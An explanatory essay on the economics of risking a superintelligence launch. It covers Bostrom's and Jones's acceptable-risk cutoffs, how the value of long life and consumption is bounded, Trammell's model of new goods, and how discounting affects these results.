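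Hazard rates from separate causes add up. If there were also a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the total hazard rate would be 0.17% a year, and life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 590. Even perfect medicine and perfect safety from accidents could not raise it above 1,000 years.

### Launch or never launch

Bostrom's simplest model, described earlier, sets 40 remaining years without superintelligence against 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if x, the risk that it kills everyone, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The general version also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ be the hazard rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year in each case. Expected quality-adjusted life is q₀/m₀ without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with one,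 so launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom calculates these cutoffs:

| Quality of life after success | 60 years left after success | 1,400 years left after success |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

Extra years beyond 1,400 make little difference to most people's decision. Raising the figure to 14,000 years moves the cutoff from 97.1% to 99.7%, which matters only to someone who thinks disaster is almost certain.

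Other assumptions matter more. If a successful launch brought rejuvenation only one time in ten and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, success would give people 176 years on average, and the cutoff would be 77%.

The model also assumes that people would never achieve rejuvenation without superintelligence. If they would achieve it in 30 years, about 47% of people now alive would survive until then, at the 2.5% yearly death rate that a remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies. Average life expectancy without a launch would then be about 680 years, and the cutoff would fall to 51%. If the discovery took 100 years, the cutoff would be 89%. Bostrom recognises that a breakthrough against ageing from another source would strengthen the case for waiting, which he examines in separate models of when to launch.

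### Do later years count for less?

These cutoffs give every year equal weight, but Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way. Few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails, and he thinks many would refuse even if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

Bostrom represents this with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the amount of life and γ is its curvature. At γ = 0 every year counts equally, and the higher γ is, the faster the value of each additional year falls. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26. He applies the function to quality-adjusted years after discounting later ones. The table uses years without quality adjustment or discounting, to isolate the effect of curvature, so its cutoffs are not Bostrom's own.

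| How years count | Value of 1,400 years relative to 40 | Cutoff, 1,400 years | Cutoff, 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (γ = 0) | 35 times | 97% | 33% |
| γ = 0.15 | 21 times | 95% | 29% |
| γ = 0.26 | 14 times | 93% | 26% |
| γ = 0.35 | 10 times | 90% | 23% |
| Exponential, with a ceiling | 6.7 times | 85% | 31% |

With any γ below 1, the value of a life grows ever more slowly as the life gets longer, but it has no upper limit. The last row uses a different utility formula, which Bostrom includes as a check. Its value, (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, never exceeds 1/κ. With his κ of 0.004, even an endless life would be worth only 6.8 times as much as 40 years of life, so the cutoff could not exceed about 85%. Bostrom prefers the first formula because it usually fits the studies better. But the people answering such studies have experienced only ordinary lifespans, so a good fit is weak evidence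 about the value of a thousandth year.

Small differences in caution can also matter a lot over such a range. At γ = 0.26, a person would risk up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining life. Someone who would risk no more than 10% has a γ of about 0.85, and would accept at most a 42% risk for the full 1,400 years. Refusing the coin toss is consistent with either value of γ. In a different model by the economist Charles Jones, halving mortality raises the risk that cautious people accept from 4% to 25% or more, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*.

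Bostrom also considers a much stricter view, on which a life is complete at about 70, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Improving the quality of life would still matter. If success added no valuable years but made the remaining 40 twice as good, the cutoff would still be 50%. The view would also give more weight to the interests of the young, who have not yet had a full life and could lose the chance in a failed launch.

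He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. This is good evidence against the idea that people have had all the life they want by 70, but it doesn't show that a healthy person of 700 would still want more.

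### Would a very long life become tedious?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that she would not. His 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has already happened to her. She has become bored and cold, and refuses to take the elixir again.

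Williams's argument rests on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as the desire to raise a child or finish a book. A desire for food is not categorical if she wants food only on the assumption that she will be alive. If her character stays the same, he argues, she will eventually satisfy or abandon all her categorical desires, and life will become tedious. If her character changes enough to keep supplying new ones forever, he doubts that the distant future person's life would fulfil anything she hopes for now.

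John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures are repeatable. A person may want to climb a certain mountain only once, to prove that she can, but enjoy music, good food or the company of friends again and again if she spaces them out. Williams's second possibility also seems less troubling if the change is gradual. Many people of 70 have different aims from those they had at 20, and few wish they had died in between. But nobody has lived much past 120, so we don't know whether repeatable pleasures would last for thousands of years.

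Another reply is that a long life need not be compulsory. If people could stop treatment whenever they wished, those who became bored would not have to live on for centuries. Extra time might be worthless to them, but it would not make their lives worse.

Thomas Nagel came close to the opposite conclusion in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He wrote that he would always choose living another week over dying in a few minutes, and inferred that he would be glad to live for ever. Even if he was right, the value of his life could have an upper limit if the value of each extra week fell quickly enough.

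Tedium would have a modest effect on the launch decision unless it set in early. If the first 300 years were good and the rest worthless, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 87%.

Many people say they want far less than 300 years. In *Living to 120 and Beyond*, a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of American adults said they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38% said they would. About two-thirds thought that most other people would take the treatment. The median ideal lifespan was 90. A 50-year-old with 30 years left who truly wanted to live only to 90 could gain just ten years from a successful launch, so her cutoff would be 25%. She might want to live longer if she reached 90 in the health of a 20-year-old.

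## Do gains in consumption run out?

A superintelligence could also make people much richer, letting them consume far more goods and services. If machines did most research and most other work, output might grow by 10% a year or more, instead of the roughly 2% typical in the United States. But an extra $1,000 a year matters much more to someone living on $5,000 than to someone living on $500,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. How fast marginal utility falls determines whether greater wealth could make people better off without limit.

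### How curvature creates a ceiling

Economists usually represent the benefit of consumption with this utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption in one year, γ is the curvature, and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death. When γ is 1, the natural logarithm of c replaces the fraction. Bostrom's function for length of life has the same form, but his γ of 0.26 applies to years of life, not dollars.

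The value of an extra dollar to a person with consumption c is proportional to 1/c^γ. Doubling her consumption therefore halves the value of her next dollar when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

When γ is above 1, utility never exceeds ū because each doubling of consumption adds only a fixed fraction, 2^(1−γ), of what the previous doubling added, so the gains have a finite total. For example, if γ is 2 and consumption starts at 1, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, and the total gain never exceeds 1. When γ is 1, every doubling adds the same utility, about 0.69, so the total can grow forever.

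How much room is left below the ceiling depends on ū. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the utility of being dead at zero and works out ū from what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life then has a utility of 6, and the function gives these values:

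| Consumption relative to today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for an average American today.

A ceiling can also be too far away to matter. With γ at 1.01, the ceiling is 106, and getting halfway there from today's 6 would take about 10^30 times today's consumption. With γ at 2, doubling consumption is enough to get halfway.

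### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones uses this function to ask how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The figures here are from the 2023 working paper, which a journal has since published as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

In his simple model, consumption grows at a rate g while an AI is running, but each year the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT).

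One more year adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. It also costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. Society should keep the AI running until the two are equal, which happens when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is now 6 for Americans and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. The right side is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, it is 10.

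| Curvature | Consumption when society stops, relative to today | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

Let c be consumption as a multiple of its initial level. When γ is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold. American income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%.

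If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

The model also predicts that poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. She would still want to run the AI at a yearly risk of 2%.

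However, the function gives wrong results at low levels of consumption. With γ at 2, utility falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means anyone living on less would be better off dead, yet a great many people live on less and value their lives. If the function is wrong at a seventh of American consumption, it may also be unreliable at a thousand times American consumption.

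### Why infinite consumption adds so little

Jones's richer model replaces the choice of how long to run the AI with a single decision about whether to launch it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year for ever, and people have a 1% risk of dying each year, so their life expectancy is 100 years. Launching the AI carries a one-off risk that everyone dies immediately. If humanity survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme version of what economists call a singularity. The AI may also halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case.

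| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff for γ = 2 by only about two percentage points, because ordinary growth would take people most of the way to the ceiling. Jones discounts later years at 1% a year after allowing for births, which, combined with the 1% risk of death, makes the whole future count as 50 years for each person alive now. At the ceiling of 7 per year, those years would be worth 350. Growth of 2% a year yields 325, growth of 10% yields 342, and infinite consumption yields 350. A gamble that raises the total from 325 to 350 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything is below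 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% growth would be as good as a singularity, because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates.

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking to reach it. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, but that is only weak evidence that γ is above 1. He also notes that many economists focus on values above 1.

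The ceiling limits the utility of a single year but not the number of years, so longer life can still add value. Halving mortality makes the future count as about 67 years instead of 50. At a utility of 7 per year, those years are worth 467, and the cutoff rises to 30.4%. In Jones's words, lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. Some of the gain comes from a larger population, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed and adds up everyone's utility. With much less discounting, the cutoffs for halved mortality exceed 90%.

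Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion about consumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare scenarios in which AI takes over the economy, some of which end in extinction. A planner acting for humanity with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might refuse to develop the AI unless the risk could be eliminated. Only unbounded utility can reverse this result, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

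### Which curvature is right?

The evidence on γ doesn't settle whether the value of consumption has a ceiling. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. Published estimates tend to be too high because researchers are more likely to publish some results than others. After correcting for this, the paper finds a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The ceiling disappears when γ is 1, but the higher figures place the ceiling very close to today's living standards in rich countries.

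Happiness surveys from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 imply a third answer, a γ of about 1.26. Jones's formula then gives a cutoff of about 17% for 10% growth and 31% for infinite consumption. So even a modest ceiling could leave room for large gains, and much of the caution in Jones's results comes from setting γ to 2 or 3.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

Jones's simple model assumes that the economy grows only while the AI is running, and that nobody can make the AI safer before running it. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* changes both assumptions.

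If consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, people have less to gain from running it. With γ just above 1, 10% yearly growth from the AI, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction falls from about 31% to 14%. The 2% growth makes much less difference when the AI brings growth of 30% a year.

Houlden next considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The AI again brings 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk, and even then it raises the value of the future by at most 3.27%. In the other cases it does slight harm because it delays the benefits.

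People with a higher γ are more cautious, but they gain less from a pause because they would run such an AI for less time. In Jones's simple model, people with γ near 1 would run it for decades, while those with γ at 2 would run it for only about five years, so a slightly lower yearly risk would save few lives.

If each year of a pause lowers the yearly risk by about 10%, a five-year pause would bring it from 1% down to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. Houlden originally found that such pauses were best only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and in the corrected version, pausing is best in more cases.

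### New kinds of goods

All these models treat consumption as a single quantity, as if rich societies had more of what poor ones have. The economist Philip Trammell rejects that assumption in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagines that the Golden Horde, a state formed when Genghis Khan's empire split up, had only one consumer good, horses. Its economists would probably have found that more horses made people better off, but only up to a ceiling.

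Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with any number of horses and nothing else. If consumption is a single quantity, this would mean that either the American consumes more than an infinite amount or the Horde consumed nothing, and neither makes sense.

Trammell supposes that everyone in the Horde has a million horses, because a man who alone had that many would feel like Genghis Khan, and that feeling might make up for the lack of medicine and technology. When everyone has them, nobody gains status, and the modern American still seems better off.

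Another response is that statisticians have overestimated inflation and so underestimated how much consumption has grown. Economists can try to correct for a new product by estimating how much income people would need to be equally well off without it. Trammell replies that there may be no such income. If unlimited money to spend on horses can't make up for the lack of everything else, no correction to the price index will solve the problem.

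His alternative is a utility function with two inputs, total consumption C and the number of different kinds of goods N. Each kind of good gives a limited amount of utility, however much of it someone has. If all goods cost the same, she spreads her consumption evenly over them, and her utility is

N × [1 − (N/C)^(γ−1)]/(γ−1).

As C grows, this approaches a ceiling of N/(γ−1). With γ at 2, the formula simplifies to N × (1 − N/C), which gives the following values:

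| Kinds of goods (N) | Total consumption (C) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 10 | Infinite | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 16 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90 |

Someone with 20 kinds of goods and a total consumption of 100 is better off than someone with infinite amounts of 10 kinds. If total consumption (C) and the number of kinds of goods (N) both grow tenfold, so does utility. The formula allows this to continue indefinitely, so welfare per person can grow without limit even though the benefit from each good has a ceiling.

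Variety alone is not enough, though. With a total consumption of 100, utility can't exceed 25, however many kinds of goods there are. If the person spread her consumption over more than 50 kinds, she would have too little of each, so she would choose 50 and ignore the rest.

This makes solving new problems different from producing more. Making the same cars at a tenth of the cost increases C, while giving people something they could not previously have bought at any price increases N. Jones's low cutoffs would be about right if a superintelligence increased only C, but they could be far too low if it also increased N. If γ is 2 and a successful launch brings infinite consumption, the acceptable-risk cutoff is 7.1% when the ceiling stays at 7. The cutoff rises to 15.6% if the launch also raises the ceiling to 7.7, and to 54% if it doubles the ceiling to 14. These figures assume that people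 would never get the new goods without superintelligence.

### Are new goods different enough?

Most new products don't raise the ceiling. Trammell's example is a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which gives people nothing that two ordinary loaves wouldn't. Economists have often gone further and assumed that enough of the old goods can make up for any missing one. Trammell instead treats the goods in his model as complements, so that no quantity of some can replace the others, though he accepts that real goods are a mixture of complements and substitutes. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon, 2019) similarly distinguishes new groups of products from new brands. In Scanlon's model, new groups make future spending more valuable, which gives people a reason to save.

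The most convincing examples of new goods come from medicine. In a presentation of their research, Trammell and Jones mention Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. An antibiotic might have saved him, but nobody could sell him one. However, a drug that saves lives mainly adds years, and Jones's model already counts those separately. To show that the ceiling on the value of a year has risen, Trammell needs goods that improve life without prolonging it, such as recorded music, air travel or the internet. It is less obvious that no amount of older goods could make up for the lack of these.

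Jess Riedel raised a different objection in a comment on Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). He argued that the results come from the shape of the utility function, not from the difference between old and new goods. An uninvented good is much like one that nobody wants to buy at its current price. This suggests that Trammell's model can also be described as having a fixed limit on how much all possible goods together could benefit a person, with each invention making more of that benefit attainable. The question is then whether the list of possible, sufficiently different goods ever ends.

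Riedel also doubts that all human goals have a ceiling. Some people might want to explore the Andromeda galaxy or build computers the size of Jupiter, and they would always have a use for more resources. If so, welfare could be unbounded for those people even without new goods.

### Do people tire of variety?

Even an endless supply of new kinds of goods might not raise welfare without limit, because the gain from each new kind could shrink too fast. If each kind adds half as much as the last, the total has a ceiling, just as it does for doublings of consumption when γ is 2. The total has no ceiling if each kind adds as much as the last, or even if the gains shrink slowly, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

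The supply of new goods need not speed up either. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) shows that a constant number of new goods per year can keep measured output growing in the long run if prices and quantities follow a typical product's life cycle. In Trammell's model, a constant number of new goods per year would raise the ceiling on welfare by the same amount each year. Welfare would then have no upper limit, but it would grow by a shrinking percentage.

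Time may be a tighter limit. Trammell's function includes money but not time. Someone who splits her waking day among a hundred activities has about ten minutes for each, and at some point a new activity can only replace an old one. The average household already buys a tiny fraction of the varieties on sale. New goods could still help by being better than those they replace, or by suiting people with unusual tastes, but these gains are smaller than those from adding a new kind of good to everything she already enjoys.

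Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of books. Anyone with an internet connection can have as many free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as she likes, so more copies are worthless to her, and she spends her money on new books. He thinks economic growth in rich countries may have worked like this for a long time, with people getting nearly all they want of one thing and moving on to the next. But he says he has "no idea" how people would weigh variety against quantity if output grew by 30% a year for 25 years, which would multiply it by about 700.

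### What the evidence shows

The way people save and invest is some evidence for Trammell's view. They avoid financial risk as if γ were high, accepting much lower returns on bonds than on shares. Yet they save for a richer future as if γ were low. If γ were high, an extra dollar would be worth little to them by then. New goods could explain the difference. Suppose that γ is 2, consumption grows by 2% a year and the range of goods grows by 1%. Consumption per good then grows by only 1% a year, so the value of an extra dollar falls by 2% a year instead of 4%. An economist who ignored the new goods would infer from people's saving that γ was 1. But the same pattern could also come from habit, since people who get used to luxuries go on wanting more money, or from the wish to keep up with richer neighbours.

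Surveys of wellbeing offer him less support. Doubling income raises wellbeing by about 0.3 points out of 10. At that rate, someone who rates her life at 7 would reach 10 after ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in income. Surveys could not detect any improvement after that, because the scale stops at 10. In rich countries, once researchers account for factors such as health and social support, income has no significant effect, even over time. If new goods had greatly improved life in those countries, one might expect the answers to show it. However, people may judge their lives by the standards of their own time, in which case a 7 today could describe a much better life than a 7 in 1960.

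Trammell and Jones avoid such scales by using the value of a statistical life. Between 1940 and 2024 it grew by 6.0% a year, while the value of an extra dollar fell by 3.7% a year. Subtracting the second rate from the first shows that the utility of an American's remaining life grew by about 2.3% a year. That is a much larger gain than the doubling that a fixed, bounded utility function implies. They suggest that new and better goods raised the upper bound on utility.

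The timing fits that explanation poorly. Nearly all the growth came before 1980. Since then, by the same measure, lifetime utility has fallen by 0.5% a year, even though personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread during that time. An interest rate one percentage point lower would turn the fall into a rise of the same size, so the method can't show whether lifetime utility rose or fell. Trammell also warns in *Utility Growth and the VSL* against comparing recent official figures with the older ones, because researchers estimated the two in different ways.

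The rise before 1980 is harder to dismiss. Trammell tests it by assuming savers could earn about 7% a year without risk, a rate he calls absurdly high. Lifetime utility still grows by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% in a deliberately optimistic calculation based on consumption alone.

But he lists four other possible explanations. The value of a statistical life may have risen more slowly than the data suggest. People may have become more afraid of death, for example because fewer of them believed in heaven. They may have come to see certain jobs as more dangerous. Or the value of an extra dollar may have fallen faster than savers expected. Trammell thinks the gap is too large for any one explanation, and takes the gap as slight evidence for all five.

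We could not settle the matter from ordinary growth figures either. Suppose, to use Trammell's example, that food production grows by 5% a year and someone invents the string quartet, whose output grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music too. But as they get nearly all the food they want, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Real GDP is eventually lower than if nobody had invented the string quartet. A superintelligence that solved many new problems could therefore do people more good than one that only multiplied existing goods, yet produce slower measured growth.

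New goods could also make people less careful. In many economic models, people spend more on safety as they get richer because they have little else worth buying. If there is always something new to enjoy, they have less reason to spend on safety. Trammell points out that people who care most about the long-term future might therefore want to slow the introduction of new goods for a while, even though those goods are the main source of long-term gains in his model.

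## Does discounting keep the value finite?

Even if there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, endless years could add up to unlimited value. In Jones's model with γ at 2, no year is worth more than 7 units, but a million years at that limit would be worth 7 million. Economists usually keep totals like these finite by discounting, which gives later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of r, a benefit t years from now counts e^(−rt) times as much as the same benefit today.

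### Why economists discount

People discount future benefits for three common reasons. Some care less about a benefit simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. And there may be nobody alive to enjoy the benefit, in which case it is worth nothing.

The Ramsey formula, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, combines pure time preference with growing wealth:

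r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, γ is the curvature of utility and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. If γ is 2 and g is 2%, the second term, γg, is 4% a year. Economists who allow for extinction usually include its yearly probability in ρ.

*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) compares the figures that leading economists have used for climate change. The last column shows what $1,000 in a hundred years is worth today at each discount rate.

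| Economist | ρ | γ | g | Discount rate | $1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $7 |
| Weitzman (2007) | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2 |

Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government, thought that only the possibility of extinction justified discounting wellbeing, and his 0.1% discount rate allows for that. William Nordhaus favoured spending much less on climate change, and Greaves attributes the disagreement almost entirely to their different discount rates.

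Most of Nordhaus's 5% comes from growing wealth, which is a reason to discount dollars but not years of life. A utility function already accounts for rich people gaining less from an extra dollar, so discounting utility for growth as well would count that effect twice. A 2005 French government report set ρ at zero and still discounted money at 4% over the first 30 years. If we measure the benefits of superintelligence in wellbeing or years of life, only pure time preference and the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit can justify discounting them.

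### When an endless stream has a finite total

Suppose a cure is worth $1 trillion in its first year, and that value grows by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of each year's benefit shrinks by about 1% a year, and the total over all future years is $1 trillion/(0.03 − 0.02), or $100 trillion. About $63 trillion of that comes in the first century.

At a discount rate of 1%, the benefits grow faster than the discounting shrinks them. The first century is worth $172 trillion, the first thousand years about $2.2 million trillion, and the total has no limit. At exactly 2%, the discounting cancels the growth, so every year adds $1 trillion in present value and the total is again infinite.

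A stream that starts at B a year, grows at a rate k and is discounted at a rate r has a total value of B/(r − k) if r is greater than k, and no finite value otherwise.

By this test, a stream of goods can have a finite total value even when the lives of the people enjoying them do not. If a benefit grows in line with consumption, r − k equals ρ + (γ − 1) × g. With γ at 2 and 2% growth, that is 2% even if ρ is zero, so the money total is finite. But each year of life is still worth nearly 7 units, however rich people are, and with ρ at zero the value of those years adds up to infinity. The totals differ because the wellbeing total includes the value of being alive, while the money total includes only extra goods for people who are alive anyway.

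### The chance that nobody is there

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the risk that one person dies from the risk that everyone does. A purely selfish person should discount for both, because either would end her consumption. For someone who cares equally about all her descendants, new births offset ordinary deaths. Her discount rate is the death rate plus the yearly extinction risk minus the birth rate, so only the extinction risk remains when births equal deaths.

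As with individual lifespans, a constant yearly extinction risk of 0.1% gives humanity another 1,000 years on average, and a risk of 1% gives it 100. This produces the paradox in the title, that people who believe extinction is more likely have less reason to invest in preventing it. Removing a one-off 1% chance of extinction today saves an average of ten years of human history if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but one year if it is 1%. The paradox is weaker for measures that permanently reduce the yearly risk, since halving it doubles humanity's expected future in both cases.

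A constant extinction risk keeps the total finite if the annual risk exceeds the combined growth rate of population and welfare per person. But the risk may not be constant. If it is 0.1% a year for the first century and halves every century after that, humanity has about an 82% chance of never dying out, and the expected number of future years is infinite. Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could reduce many other threats to humanity. If it reduced them quickly enough and permanently, it would remove the best reason for expecting the total to be finite.

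### Jones's results with little discounting

Jones recalculates his acceptable-risk cutoffs for infinite consumption with a much lower discount rate.

| Curvature | Usual discounting | Usual discounting, mortality halved | Little discounting | Little discounting, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| γ = 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| γ = 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

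If the AI does not reduce mortality, less discounting makes people more cautious. With γ at 2, infinite consumption adds 25 units to the value of the future under Jones's usual discounting and 39 under the lower rate. It can never add more than 50, because ordinary growth would already bring people close to the ceiling on utility. But the value that a catastrophe would destroy grows without limit as discounting approaches zero, so the highest risk people would accept falls towards zero.

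Halving mortality reverses this. The model's combined rate is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate, so a lower death rate makes the future count for more. In the low-discount case, the combined rate is 0.55% a year without the AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future count as about 180 years and 2,000 years, respectively, for each person now alive. If the rate with the AI fell to zero, welfare with the AI would be infinite while welfare without it would stay finite, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

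This result depends heavily on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, which means that if fewer people die, the population grows faster for ever. Suppose the birth rate is 1% and pure time preference is 0.55%, which is one way to get his figures. The population is then steady without the AI, but with it grows by 0.5% a year and is about 22,000 times as large after 2,000 years. Most of the benefit therefore goes to people who would otherwise never exist, and the person-affecting view doesn't count them.

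Jones replies with a second example, in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives a fixed number of years. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population once, and with no discounting the cutoff is 50%. He concludes that the fixed birth rate isn't important. The cutoff does stay high, but 50% is far below 91%. If births fell enough to keep the population steady, longer lives would add nothing to the total, because fewer people would each live longer. With γ at 2, the cutoff would return to 3.1%.

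The model also assumes that humanity faces no further risk of extinction once it survives the launch. With γ at 2, a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes, whether or not the AI is launched, would lower the 91.2% cutoff to about 78%, and a 1% yearly risk would lower it to 36%.

### Discounting can favour an earlier or a later launch

Bostrom models people's risk of death separately, so his discount rate reflects only pure time preference. The table shows how long people should wait to launch if an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and safety research cuts that risk by 10% a year. Bostrom gives most of these waits, and the rest follow from his formula.

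| Discount rate | Life afterwards as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

If success only makes lives longer, discounting favours a later launch. The extra years come mostly after people would otherwise have died, so an impatient person gives them little weight, while a failed launch would deprive her of the next years of her life. If success also makes life much better, the improvement starts at once, and an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it.

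Let q be the quality of life after success relative to now, and s the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that discounting brings the launch forward exactly when (q − 1) × s is greater than the fall in yearly mortality that success would bring, which is about 2.4 percentage points in his model. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, life has to become about 1.23 times as good as it is now for this to happen. If it cuts the risk by 1% a year, life has to become about 3.4 times as good, because the waits are so long that the years before launch matter more.

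### Is it wrong to discount wellbeing?

Ramsey, after whom the formula is named, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The main argument for his view is impartiality. A headache hurts just as much in 2126 as in 2026, so it seems arbitrary to care less about curing the later one. Even a low rate has extreme effects over long periods. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that at 1% a year, the welfare of a million people 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third of one person's welfare today.

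The economist Tyler Cowen added an argument based on what is good for each person. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or a hundred years later, and her life would be slightly better if she lived later. Nobody else would be affected. The later life seems the better outcome, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, the later life counts for about 37% as much, so discounting ranks it well below the earlier one.

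Discounting also treats the past strangely. If the same rule applies to earlier times, a death in 1826 was worse than an otherwise identical death today. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee regretting their choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he values both days equally and wishes he had chosen two. Greaves notes that this regret is milder than an inconsistency that would make Ben try to reverse his plan halfway through.

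Defenders of pure time preference usually accept that impartiality matters to some extent. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that morality allows people to favour those close to them, including people close in time. He also calculated that, under plausible conditions, a zero rate of pure time preference would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations. This is harder to accept than a duty to help the poor, because the later generations would probably be richer than the people saving for them.

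Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that treating future wellbeing as equal in value to present wellbeing doesn't commit anyone to maximising total value. A parent may spend money on her own child without believing that other children's suffering matters less. How good an outcome is and how much people must sacrifice to bring it about are separate questions. Arrow's savings figure also depends on his utility function. With a higher γ, extra consumption adds less to the wellbeing of rich descendants, so a zero rate requires less saving.

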